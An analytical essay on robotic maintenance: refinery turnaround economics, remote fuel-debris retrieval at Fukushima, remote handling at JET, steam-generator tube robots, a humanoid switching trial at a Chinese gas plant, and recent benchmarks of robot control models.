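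A shortage of workers could also make expensive robots easier to justify. BuildForce Canada expected employment in heavy industrial maintenance to grow by as much as 16 per cent between 2023 and 2033. Irving offered tradespeople C$2,000 to sign on or stay, and a living allowance of C$200 a day. If a refinery can't find enough boilermakers at any reasonable wage, it has to compare the cost of a robot with the cost of a delayed restart instead of with a worker's pay.

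### The value of an earlier restart

Supporters of turnaround robots can argue that the main benefit is an earlier restart. A refinery earns nothing from a unit that is shut, so a robot that shortens the shutdown could pay for itself even if it saved no labour. Digital Refining's *Integrating capital work into turnarounds* calls the loss from a shut unit the "lost production opportunity" and gives it as the reason owners try to do as little work as possible during the shutdown.

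Refiners seldom publish what an outage costs them. PEMEX reported losing $12.3 million because the Deer Park accident left it unable to use the amine unit and the processes that depended on it. Assuming contract labour costs $100 an hour in total, that sum would pay for 123,000 hours, while halving the cleaning work at Regina would save 33,000. The comparison supports the idea that lost production can matter more than wages, but PEMEX's figure doesn't come with the length of the outage, so it doesn't give a cost per day. The accident was also unplanned, whereas a refiner can prepare for a planned turnaround by building up fuel stocks and choosing a quiet season.

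Suppose the Saint John refinery, which can process 320,000 barrels a day, earns $10 on each barrel after paying for the crude. A complete shutdown would then cost $3.2 million a day in lost earnings. That is about twice the cost of labour, which at $100 an hour comes to about $1.5 million a day when spread over the 59 days in which contractors could open equipment. If only a third of the refinery's earnings stop, the loss is about $1.1 million a day, less than the labour bill. Lost production therefore costs "far more" than wages only when most of the plant is down or margins are high.

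Even so, restarting a fully closed refinery one day earlier would be worth as much as 32,000 hours of labour, almost the same as halving all the cleaning at Regina. That is a strong incentive to buy faster machines, but only for jobs on the critical path. This is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before, and it determines how long the turnaround takes. If overhauling the cracking unit takes 58 days and cleaning the heat exchangers elsewhere takes 20, cutting the cleaning to 10 days doesn't bring the restart forward. A robot that saved two days of welding inside the cracking unit would be worth far more, but machines are worst at that kind of cramped, irregular repair.

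## Repair by remote control at nuclear sites

Refineries usually leave cramped, irregular repairs to people. Radiation keeps people out of parts of some nuclear sites, so the owners spend years and large sums on machines that may do only one task. These projects are a good test of what machines can repair when cost is less of a limit.

The hardest such task is removing the melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station in north-eastern Japan. After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, the cooling failed and the fuel in three reactors melted. ABC News' *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel* puts the amount at about 880 tons. By December 2026 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had removed 0.88 grams, about a billionth of the total.

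### Two samples from Unit 2

Some of the melted fuel in Unit 2 ran out of the bottom of the reactor vessel and solidified on the floor below, inside a concrete pedestal. A steel containment vessel surrounds both the reactor vessel and the pedestal. TEPCO reached the floor through an opening that staff had once used to move control-rod equipment. It used a telescopic device that could extend up to 22 metres, with a camera and a small gripper at the end. Workers pushed the device in with a string of pipes and adjusted its position by hand, so people still had to work near the opening.

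TEPCO planned the first retrieval for 2021 but postponed it by about three years, partly because of delays in developing equipment overseas, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Fukushima extracts first fuel debris sample*. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor* reports that the work was due to start on 22 August 2024 and last about two weeks. That day, workers noticed that five of the pipes were in the wrong order. Contractors had laid them out in late July, and nobody had checked their work. The crew started again in September, but TEPCO stopped the work again after two cameras failed.

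On 30 October the gripper picked up a piece of debris. This step took from 9:57 a.m. to 12:33 p.m., according to TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). The piece measured about 9 by 7 millimetres and weighed 0.693 grams, according to Japan's industry ministry (METI, 2025).

People then had to handle the sample. TEPCO (2024) would proceed only if the radiation dose 20 centimetres away was below 24 millisieverts an hour. At that limit, a worker at the same distance would receive 20 millisieverts in 50 minutes. Japan allows nuclear workers that much a year, averaged over five years. The sample passed, and on 7 November staff took it out in a sealed box, 77 days after the planned start.

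For the second attempt, TEPCO fitted new cameras and a larger gripper. Engineers also moved the gripper to the centre of rotation because the end of the device had swung about during the first attempt, which made it slow to position, according to ANS's *TEPCO to begin second trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris*. In April 2025 the device collected 0.187 grams from a spot one or two metres closer to the middle of the floor. METI dates the retrieval to 22 April, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) to 23 April.

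| Date | Tool | Debris recovered | Faults and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–November 2024 | Telescopic device | 0.693 g | Three years late; pipes in the wrong order; two cameras failed |
| April 2025 | Same device, improved | 0.187 g | No major fault reported |
| From October 2026 | Robotic arm | None yet | Aged parts, a leaking connector and a stuck brake before first use |

The aim was to collect samples of under 3 grams for analysis, so their weight is a poor measure of the tool's performance. METI reports that the first sample was full of small voids and likely to crumble, which is useful for designing tools to break up the rest. The government and TEPCO still want to finish the whole clean-up by about 2051, 40 years after the accident. Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026) reports that large-scale retrieval will start at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037 at the earliest. Even if retrieval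 started at all three reactors then, crews would have to remove about 160 kilograms a day to finish by 2051.

### The 22-metre arm

TEPCO's next tool is a 22-metre, 4.6-tonne robotic arm with 18 powered axes. IRID, a Japanese institute for nuclear decommissioning research, describes the arm's history in *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026). IRID began the project in 2017. Veolia Nuclear Solutions, a British company, supplied the underlying technology, which it had developed for maintaining fusion reactors. The arm reached Japan in July 2021 and the power station in April 2026.

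Much of the time in between went on testing and repairs. Engineers finished trials in a full-size mock-up in February 2025. The trials showed that some parts had deteriorated with age, so TEPCO replaced them before putting the arm to work. Water also got into a connector and interrupted communications, so TEPCO sealed the connector with caulking (TEPCO, 2026).

The next fault appeared on site in July 2026, when the magnetic brake on one joint wouldn't release. Each joint has a brake that holds it still when the power is off. Engineers checked the wiring, raised the voltage and shook the joint, but it stayed locked. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) concludes that the motor unit needed replacing, although staff had already replaced it once during maintenance and tested it afterwards.

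The arm has only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance as it passes through the opening in the containment vessel. On an arm this long, an error of 0.05 degrees in the joint nearest the base moves the tip by 19 millimetres. Operators therefore move it by running programs that engineers have tested on full-size copies of the opening. They run these with a mouse from a remote control centre and check the arm's position on camera and in a virtual model.

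Radiation also damages cameras. In tests, the arm's original cameras withstood less radiation than their manufacturer had specified, and TEPCO couldn't get spares. It replaced the most exposed ones with a type it had used before. These met their specification but will still receive more radiation than they can survive, so a two-armed manipulator at the entrance will replace them during the work. Tests showed that the arm can return without any working cameras. If its tip jams, TEPCO plans to cut the tip off and recover the rest.

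TEPCO inserted the arm on 2 October 2026, presumably with a new motor. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), the work should take about six months. The arm will cut away rails and cables with a high-pressure water jet and scan the interior in 3D. It is due to collect several more grams of debris in 2027. As of early December, TEPCO did not appear to have published results from the cutting.

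### Intact fuel in the same building

Radiation alone doesn't explain the slow progress. In June 2026 TEPCO began removing intact fuel from a storage pool in the Unit 2 building, where radiation is also too high for people to do the work directly. Operators use a remote-controlled machine with three cranes to lift each fuel assembly, a long bundle of fuel rods, into a shielded cask. The cask then leaves through a hole TEPCO made in the wall.

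Workers told reporters in November that the job was going smoothly. One of them credited repeated practice with dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight as the real ones, according to *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026). Such practice would have helped less with melted fuel. An intact assembly has known dimensions and a handle for lifting, whereas melted fuel has no standard shape, and engineers have seen too little of it to build an accurate copy.

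### Replacing the inside of a fusion reactor

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment near Oxford, shows how much remote repair can achieve when engineers prepare for it. JET heated hydrogen inside a ring-shaped vessel until the atoms fused. Experiments in 1997 made the inside of the vessel too radioactive for people to enter for about a year. In early 1998, operators replaced the whole divertor, the part at the bottom of the vessel that takes the exhaust heat and particles, without anyone going in.

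The dose rate inside the vessel was about 4.3 millisieverts an hour. Every 100 hours of work there would have exposed people to a combined 430 millisieverts, which is more than the combined yearly limit for 21 workers under current British rules.

In *Design for High Productivity Remote Handling*, Sykes, Collins and colleagues describe a plan for a later, much larger upgrade, which involved removing and installing 6,927 tiles and tile carriers to give the vessel an all-metal wall. At an hour per part, 16 hours a day, the work would take more than 14 months, so it was worth working hard to save even a few minutes on each part. By then JET had accumulated more than 15 years and 20,000 hours of remote operations, according to *Factors Affecting Remote Handling Productivity during Installation of the ITERLike Wall*.

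The equipment reached into the vessel on jointed booms. The main boom was 10 metres long, could carry 600 kilograms and could get within 10 millimetres of any point in the vessel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It could follow a recorded path automatically. A person in another room controlled Mascot, a pair of arms at the end of the boom. Much as on an underground loader, travel was automatic and a person took control once the machine had to touch something.

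### Feeling a bolt from another room

Mascot is a master-slave manipulator, a machine in which a remote arm copies the movements of an arm in the operator's hands. (UKAEA, Britain's fusion research agency, now calls the two arms "local" and "remote".) Sensors measure the angle of every joint on the operator's side, and motors drive the remote joints to match. When the remote arm meets an obstacle, it falls behind, and the controller uses the gap to work out a force:

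force = k × (position of operator's arm − position of remote arm)

The remote arm pushes on the obstacle with this force, and motors in the arm the operator holds push back on the operator's hand with the same force. If k is 1,000 newtons per metre and the remote arm is stuck against a tile, an operator whose hand moves 2 centimetres further feels 20 newtons, about the weight of 2 kilograms. A higher k makes a hard surface feel harder, but even a short delay in the signal can then make both arms shake.

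Force feedback matters because a camera shows force poorly. A bolt that has started to cross-thread may look normal on a screen, but it becomes hard to turn after a fraction of a turn. An operator who feels that resistance can back the bolt out before it jams. With only the camera image, the operator might not notice the problem until the thread was damaged.

Operators can't correct every error in position by feel. A boom that is accurate to 10 millimetres can't by itself put a bolt into a hole with half a millimetre to spare. Designers of remotely maintained equipment therefore add guide pins that bring a part into line as it slides on. Bolts have tapered tips that guide them into the hole, and they stay attached to the part when an operator loosens them, because a dropped bolt could take hours to recover. Using one size of bolt throughout also avoids changing tools.

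Mascot can also use ordinary hand tools with small adaptations, which helps when something unexpected happens. Most jobs, though, followed a procedure that the operators had practised. When operators rehearse in a mock-up, they may find that the arm's elbow hits a wall or that a cable blocks the camera. They can then change the procedure before an expensive machine gets stuck inside the vessel, but only if the mock-up matches the real place.

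### How much slower remote work is

Remote work takes much longer than the same work by hand, but there are few good measurements of how much longer. No one seems to have published a comparison for a JET repair done both ways. The operator's skill makes a large difference too. When three qualified operators installed 50 of JET's tiles, their times varied widely. JET had only three or four such operators because few people passed the selection and training.

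The slower pace also understates the extra labour, because a remote job needs more people at once:

labour ratio = time ratio × crew ratio

Suppose a fitter could replace a part by hand in 10 minutes, while the remote job takes an hour and needs four people, one each to operate the arms, move the boom, control the cameras and follow the procedure. The remote job takes six times as long and uses 24 times as much labour.

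Preparation adds far more labour. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* reports that refurbishing the remote equipment to help dismantle the reactor took more than 400,000 hours of work, including research, testing and training. That is about 200 person-years, or nearly half the labour of the 2026 turnaround at Saint John, not counting the dismantling itself. At JET, remote handling kept people away from the radiation but doesn't appear to have reduced the total human work.

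### Steam generator tubes

Machines also do routine remote repairs at ordinary nuclear power stations. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of narrow tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. A cracked tube could let radioactive water into the steam, so plants inspect the tubes during refuelling shutdowns, when the reactor is off but the inside of the generator is still radioactive.

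The tubes all end in a thick steel plate with a regular grid of holes. A small robot hangs under the plate by pushing expanding fingers into some of the holes. To move, it grips a new set of holes and releases the old ones. Once the robot is under the right tube, a motor feeds a probe through the tube. A coil in the probe sets up electric currents in the metal, and a crack or thin patch disturbs them. If the damage is too deep, the robot fits a plug in each end of the tube, or sometimes a sleeve inside it.

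A drawing gives the position of every hole, and all the holes are nearly the same size. The robot can correct its position by counting holes, and lessons from one tube apply to thousands of others. Contractors can also take the robot from plant to plant, like the machines they bring to refinery turnarounds. But a plug takes the tube out of service rather than restoring it, and when a generator loses too many tubes, the plant has to replace the whole generator, which is closer to construction than to repair.

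The robot needs a crew. Workers open the generator, put the robot through a narrow hatch and connect its cables, and later remove and clean it. Others run it from a control room outside the radiation area, replace worn probes and reload plugs. Analysts use software to help them decide which tubes need repair.

Robots can greatly reduce the radiation dose workers receive. Suppose the dose rate under the plate is 50 millisieverts an hour and a generator has 5,000 tubes. If workers spent one minute on each tube, their combined dose would be about 4,200 millisieverts, enough to bring 83 people to the American yearly limit of 50. If a robot does this work while four people spend half an hour each at the hatch, where the rate is 2 millisieverts an hour, their combined dose is 4 millisieverts. Dose rates vary a lot between plants, but a robot that does the long, repetitive part of the job will nearly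 always remove most of the dose.

### Knowledge, design and repetition

These cases differ in how well people know the place, whether designers prepared it for remote work, and how often the same task comes up.

| Task | Knowledge of the place | Preparation for remote work | Repetition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted fuel, Unit 2 | Partial | None in the original design | Two samples | 0.88 g recovered |
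| Fuel pool, Unit 2 | Good | New cranes and wall opening; standard fuel | Many similar assemblies | Under way, reportedly smooth |
| Wall tiles, JET | Very good | Yes | Thousands of parts | Completed |
| Steam generator tubes | Very good | Regular grid of holes | Thousands of tubes | Routine |

Knowing the site probably matters most, because preparation and practice both depend on it. Fifteen years after the accident, engineers are still finding out what Fukushima's reactors look like inside, and the insides of the reactor vessels remain largely unexplored. In March 2026, a tiny drone filmed the bottom of Unit 3's reactor vessel, and a reconstruction from the images showed a hole up to three metres across. In Unit 1, surveys found that concrete was missing from the base of the pedestal and that fallen equipment partly blocked an opening, according to JAEA's *Understanding status of structures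 inside PCV and RPV*.

A robot can change a site as well as explore it. Once TEPCO's arm has cut away the rails, the next machine will have more room, and engineers can use the scan to build a better mock-up. The pieces of debris will still differ, so removing them may never become as repetitive as checking tubes.

Most refinery repairs fall between the debris and the tiles in difficulty for a robot. Many tasks recur, and staff know the plant well and have drawings, though some are out of date. But hardly any of the equipment has guide pins or bolts that stay attached. Replacing worn parts with redesigned ones could therefore make repairs easier for robots, even if the robots didn't improve.

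### Learned control in place of an operator

TEPCO's arm is moved by programs that repeat movements engineers have tested. Learned control would instead let software work out from examples or trial and error how to handle a new situation. As of December 2026, no public result seems to show learned software making a repair inside a damaged or working reactor without a person at the controls.

Japan plans to try using robots that AI controls directly to help decommission the Fukushima nuclear plant. According to 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei, the government and TEPCO intend to set up a group with AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities by the end of 2026 to discuss these robots. Candidates include drones to survey the buildings and arms to cut up and remove pipes. The industry ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. These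 plans are good evidence that the government takes the idea seriously, but there are no results yet.

The main difficulty could be a lack of examples to train on. Two retrievals are far too few, and a simulated reactor is only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the real one. Cutting pipes is a better place to start, because the buildings contain many similar pipes and engineers can practise on spare ones elsewhere. Work on JET's tiles would have suited learning even better, because a robot could have copied thousands of similar movements by skilled operators.

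An arm that jams in the containment opening could also block the only route in for months, whereas a warehouse robot that drops a box can try again. So TEPCO has good reason to prefer a slow, tested program to software that may do something new, at least until the software has a long record in mock-ups.

### What a skilled operator can test

Engineers can use teleoperation to tell whether a robot lacks a suitable body or suitable control. Suppose an experienced fitter uses a robot's arms and cameras to replace a pump seal. If the fitter succeeds, the arms are strong and precise enough, the cameras show enough and the tools fit. The robot then mainly needs software that can make the same decisions. If the fitter fails even after much practice, better software probably won't be enough, and engineers should look first at the hardware or access to the pump.

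At Fukushima, the recorded faults seem to have been mostly problems of hardware and access. Cameras failed, a brake stuck, a gripper swung about, and rails still block the way. A smarter controller would not have freed the brake, though software might have caught the misplaced pipes, which were a human checking error. At JET, operators completed thousands of contact tasks with Mascot, so its arms were good enough for that work in that vessel, and removing the operators would have been mostly a control problem.

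A failed remote repair is harder to interpret than a successful one because the operator may have failed due to a poor picture, a slow signal or an arm with too many joints to steer at once. Software could avoid some of these problems by reading the sensors directly and moving all 18 axes of an arm together. Engineers can check whether such a problem caused the failure by repeating the test with a better view or stronger force feedback.

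A successful test can also depend on human help. If someone loosened the rusted bolts beforehand, handed over each tool and freed the arm twice when it jammed, the robot did only part of the repair. A useful trial would record the hours people spent helping and how long a fitter would have taken by hand. A robot that needs six hours for a one-hour job may still be worth using in a radioactive vessel, but rarely in a refinery unless it can work without an operator.

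## A humanoid robot in a power station's switch room

Few power stations are as dangerous to people as Fukushima, and most already run with small crews. Automatic controllers keep the turbine's speed and the generator's voltage steady, and operators in a distant control centre can start, load and stop many stations. Owners rarely publish comparable staff counts, so the table uses round numbers typical of modern stations, with assumed annual outputs of 45, 55 and 90 per cent of the maximum.

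| Station | Capacity | Permanent staff | Staff per megawatt | Labour per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro, run remotely | 100 MW | 3 (share of a roving crew) | 0.03 | 55 seconds |
| Gas, combined cycle | 600 MW | 30 | 0.05 | 75 seconds |
| Nuclear | 1,000 MW | 600 | 0.6 | 9 minutes |

The hydro station's crew visits to clear branches from the water intake, grease bearings and test the safety equipment. The gas station needs two or three operators on every shift, plus mechanics, electricians, instrument technicians and someone to manage the water chemistry. A nuclear station has far more operators and engineers per reactor, and also employs guards, radiation specialists and trainers, largely because regulators require them. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' average of 192 jobs per nuclear site is much lower than 600, probably because it also counts smaller offices.) The table leaves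 out the contractors that all three stations bring in for overhauls.

A gas-fired power station therefore has few jobs left to automate, and most of them involve going to a piece of equipment and doing something to it. Huadian, a Chinese state-owned power company, plans to use two humanoid robots for one of these jobs, switching 6,000-volt equipment on and off at its gas-fired station in Neijiang, Sichuan. *这一川企首批“人形机器人员工”试岗* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that the robots were in training in August and due to start regular duty in November. The developers were then working mainly on navigation and had yet to run through the whole switching job. As of early December, Huadian did not appear to have announced whether the robots had started or how well they performed.

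### Switching off a 6,000-volt motor

Large pumps and fans in Chinese power stations commonly run on 6,000 volts. Each motor gets its power through a circuit breaker in a steel cabinet, and dozens of similar cabinets stand in rows in the switch room. Before mechanics can work on a pump, an operator has to isolate its motor. On a typical cabinet, the steps are:

1. Read the work ticket, find the right cabinet and check its label.
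2. Open the breaker, and check from the lamps and meter that the current has stopped.
3. Insert a crank and wind the breaker back on its rails until its contacts separate from the live metal bars behind.
4. Test that the cable to the motor is dead, then connect it to earth with a second switch.
5. Lock the cabinet and hang a warning tag.

To restore power, the operator does much the same in reverse.

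The main danger is an electric arc, a current that jumps through air when the insulation fails or someone separates live contacts. The heat it releases is:

energy = arc voltage × current × time

An arc carrying 20,000 amps at 500 volts releases 2 million joules in a fifth of a second, about as much as half a kilogram of TNT. It can burn a person badly through ordinary clothes. Another danger is that an operator opens the wrong cabinet, the same kind of mistake that killed two workers at the Deer Park refinery. Cabinets usually have mechanical interlocks that block some wrong steps, such as winding out a breaker that is still closed, and these would block a robot too.

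The switch room is an easy place for a robot in several ways. The floor is flat, there is no rain, and the room is not an explosive atmosphere zone, so the robot doesn't need heavy flameproof enclosures. But the aisles are narrow. The Neijiang robots are 1.8 metres tall, and their developer says bulkier machines could knock against the cabinets. In navigation tests, the developer aimed to position the robots to within centimetres. The robot then has to use its cameras to guide its hand to a knob and to check that the knob has turned.

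A similar system uses a Unitree H2 humanoid. According to Guangming Online's *变电站迎来新“员工”* (2026), software reads the work ticket from the site's control system and converts it into a list of cabinets and actions. The robot checks the state of the equipment before and after each action. Supervisors watch on video and can stop the robot or steer it remotely. The article reads like the supplier's own account and gives no success rate.

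### A motor in the cabinet instead

A humanoid robot is more complex than it needs to be for turning a crank. Most modern breakers at this voltage already open and close by an electrical signal from the control room. Manufacturers also sell motors that wind the breaker in and out and operate the earthing switch, so an operator can do the whole job from another room and check the result by camera.

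Whether robots or motors cost less depends mainly on the number of cabinets. State Grid, China's largest grid company, plans to pay an average of about 800,000 yuan for each robot it buys in 2026. If Huadian's two robots cost the same, and fitting motors to one cabinet costs 20,000 yuan (a guess), the robots would cost as much as motors for 80 cabinets. For a new station, motors look like the better choice because a robot can fall over or walk to the wrong cabinet.

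A robot is easier to justify in an old station. Fitting motors means taking each cabinet out of service, and there may be no suitable motor kit for some old designs. A robot can work with the cabinets as they are, and it might later learn other jobs. Huadian may also be using the switch room to gain experience with humanoids, in which case the cost of motors matters less.

Wages alone would hardly justify the purchase:

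payback time = price ÷ (hours replaced per year × hourly labour cost)

If switching takes 500 person-hours a year at 60 yuan an hour, two robots costing 1.6 million yuan would take 53 years to pay for themselves. To be worth buying, they have to improve safety or do work outside the switch room as well.

### How general-purpose robots learn to move

Older kinds of factory robot repeat a path that an engineer has programmed. Most general-purpose robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "turn the left knob", and produces the robot's next movements. The model updates these movements anywhere from a few times to dozens of times a second, so the robot can respond when something shifts.

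Training starts with teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and the movements of every joint. In the simplest version, engineers then adjust the network to minimise:

Σ (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

If a robot trained by imitation drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, it sees images that were not in its training data, makes a worse prediction and drifts further. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, adds two training stages after imitation. First, people correct the robot while it works, which gives it examples of recovering from mistakes. The robot then practises alone and learns from which attempts went well. The company reports that practice more than doubled output on some of its hardest tasks and could cut the failure rate by half or more.

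The newer π0.7 model learns from many kinds of robot, recordings of people and robots' own attempts. Physical Intelligence found that simply mixing these data gave poor results, so the company labels them with extra context. This lets it keep failed or slow attempts in the training data, labelled as such.

Training data for robots is still scarce. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real movements. Yicai's *从战略配售到实体合营* (2026) cites an estimate by a Chinese government research institute that a breakthrough like ChatGPT's would take about 10 million hours of useful data, or a year's work by 21,200 robots producing around 470 useful hours each. The world has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of good data. Nobody knows whether 10 million is the right target, and recent results from language models suggest that robots may need less.

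General language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now control robots too, although that is not their main purpose. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot tests, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots.

### Success rates in the best recent tests

The most informative test is Ember-0, by the robotics company XDOF. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each, and people label every dropped object and collision. The tasks include tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl and finding a hidden pen. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6 per cent of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent and unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Luck doesn't explain the 21.6-point improvement, since it would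 typically shift the average over 480 runs by no more than about 4 points.

Robots do better when their programs are prepared in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and refined programs for eight tasks, and a two-armed robot then ran them without the model's help. The robot succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. TEPCO's arm at Fukushima also runs tested programs, but in the experiment AI wrote them. This approach would suit a switch room, where a robot would work on the same cabinets repeatedly.

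Whole jobs are harder for robots than short tasks. Robots' Last Exam, a test released in November 2026, is set in ten real workplaces and includes making milk tea and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Scores on other tests of long tasks are much higher. 齐 (2026) reports a record 75.7 per cent on LADDER-Lite in *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩*.

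Long tasks are hard partly because errors multiply:

chance of completing the job = (chance of completing each step)^number of steps

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a ten-step job about 90 per cent of the time. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs, it needs 99.9 per cent accuracy on each step, unless it can notice a mistake and try again. Noticing mistakes is also a weak point. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI agents and found that they could reach early goals but then lose hold of an object or stop before the job was physically complete. In a switch room, a robot that stopped early could leave a breaker halfway out.

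Unfamiliar surroundings lower success rates, but less than they used to. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot scored 92.5 per cent on short tasks it had trained for and 82.5 per cent on long tasks in an unfamiliar setting. Without the paper's method, the model scored 47.5 per cent on the long tasks. The long-task scores give credit for each completed step, so the share of tasks finished may be lower. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such models usually cope better with new lighting than with a new camera angle or starting position. A humanoid that walks up to a cabinet and stops a few centimetres to one side changes both its camera angle and its starting position.

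Small tests can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. *Beyond Data Scaling* used ten runs per task, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten runs in about one test out of 18. China's planning template for humanoid trials at state companies, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计表*, includes a sample job, plugging in high-voltage test leads, that requires a success rate of at least 99 per cent. A robot would need about 300 runs without a failure to demonstrate that rate with reasonable confidence.

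### Hours between failures

Published figures on how long robots work without help are much rarer than published success rates. Physical Intelligence had one robot make espresso for a whole day, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for hours without interruption. At sites where customers use its models, people still stand by to intervene. One customer credits a newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

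CCTV's *闯关升级！迈入工作一线，人形机器人成“明星员工”* (2026) reports that one of eight humanoids at a tablet factory in Nanchang jammed 31 times in a single day, which would be once every 23 minutes over a 12-hour shift. The factory's first two robots, however, had run stably for 3,000 hours since March. That figure is probably their combined total, because a single robot would have had to work almost around the clock to reach it by early July.

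China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives the account of AgiBot, the robots' maker, of what seems to be the same production line. Eight robots sorted good tablets from bad ones day and night for six days in June without an error. AgiBot's account doesn't mention jams. The factory's manager told CCTV that the robots were still less efficient than people or ordinary robot arms.

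Practice and small changes to the workplace can help humanoids a lot. At a parcel centre in Shenzhen, they went from sorting about 100 items an hour to 900 in six months, or 85 per cent of the human rate, according to CCTV. Staff recorded more demonstrations and replaced the flat sorting table with a sloping one, so the robots had to turn and bend less. In Nanchang, robots kept pressing the tablets' power button until engineers altered the gripper by 5 millimetres.

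### Production and prices

Humanoids are no longer rare. AgiBot built its 15,000th robot in June 2026 and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 that year. Yicai expected total humanoid output in 2026 to exceed 100,000. Production numbers don't measure how many robots do useful work, since buyers also use humanoids for research, displays and collecting training data.

Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500, and Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Industrial robots currently cost far more. The State Grid plan covers 5,000 robot dogs, 3,000 two-armed inspection robots and 500 humanoids for work on live power lines. Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, puts the total cost at about 6.8 billion yuan, an average of 800,000 yuan per robot.

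Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked day and night in place of labor costing $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the robot works as fast as a person and always has something to do, and in a switch room it would stand idle most of the day.

### Touch, control or durability

People who follow robotics disagree about what humanoids lack most. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, stresses touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot hands have few touch sensors or none. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarises the argument as saying that robots lack the sensors to collect the training data that human dexterity depends on. She adds the usual reply that robots could combine other sensors, much as driverless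 cars use lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

Recent results count against a strong version of Brooks's argument. Robots with cameras and simple grippers can fold laundry and make coffee, tasks that seemed to need touch a few years ago. But 量子位 notes that success rates still drop sharply when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects. Turning a switch needs little touch, because a sensor in the wrist can measure the twisting force. Touch matters more for fitting a pump seal or starting a bolt in its thread, where JET's operators relied on force feedback.

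Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. He thinks these examples show that "a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work". Cotra also leans towards thinking that "brains" are the bigger problem.

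Ember-0 supports them. Its success rate doubled in two months because the model changed, so the robot's arms must have been capable of many tasks that the older model failed. The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included* also supports them. It reports that the π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an industrial robot it had never used for folding and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence says this matched experienced human operators trying that robot for the first time.

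Binder's historical examples are weaker evidence about humanoids. A person with a split-hook prosthesis usually has another hand, and can feel some of the hook's force through its control cable. The remote-controlled arms were mostly expensive machines doing carefully prepared jobs, with a crew to look after them. These examples show that skilled work doesn't require a human-like hand, but they don't show that a $20,000 humanoid would last a year in a power station.

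Lee's main concern is durability. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, sending it back to the factory. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. The Nanchang robots have probably lasted longer than a week, but they lift tablets, which is light work. No manufacturer seems to have published how many hours its humanoids run between repairs under heavy loads.

Frequent breakdowns wouldn't necessarily cancel out the labour saved. If a robot failed after every 168 hours of work and took a technician eight hours to repair, each hour of its work would need less than three minutes of repair. The cost of parts could still make the robot uneconomic, and at a remote substation the technician's journey might take longer than the repair. Lee's objection is therefore mainly about cost. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people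 redesigned equipment for them, such as by fitting bigger knobs.

Control has been the largest measured weakness, but it is also improving fastest. As it improves, hands and worn parts will cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so Brooks and Lee could be right about heavy repair work even if Binder is right about switches.

### Robots for live lines and turbine blades

Machines built for a single job already do some of the power industry's dangerous work. Live-line robots connect or repair cables while the current is on, so customers keep their supply. *视频｜太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业* (李, 2026) reports that in Beijing in June 2026, workers handed a connecting wire to a robot, which attached it to a 10,000-volt line in eight minutes. Two people could assemble the robot in five minutes. Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) describes similar work on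 another 10,000-volt line in November.

The Beijing robot kept people's hands away from the live wire, but at least two people still had to bring it, assemble it and pass it the wire. It may save no labour. Its benefit is safety, as with the machines that clean refinery tubes.

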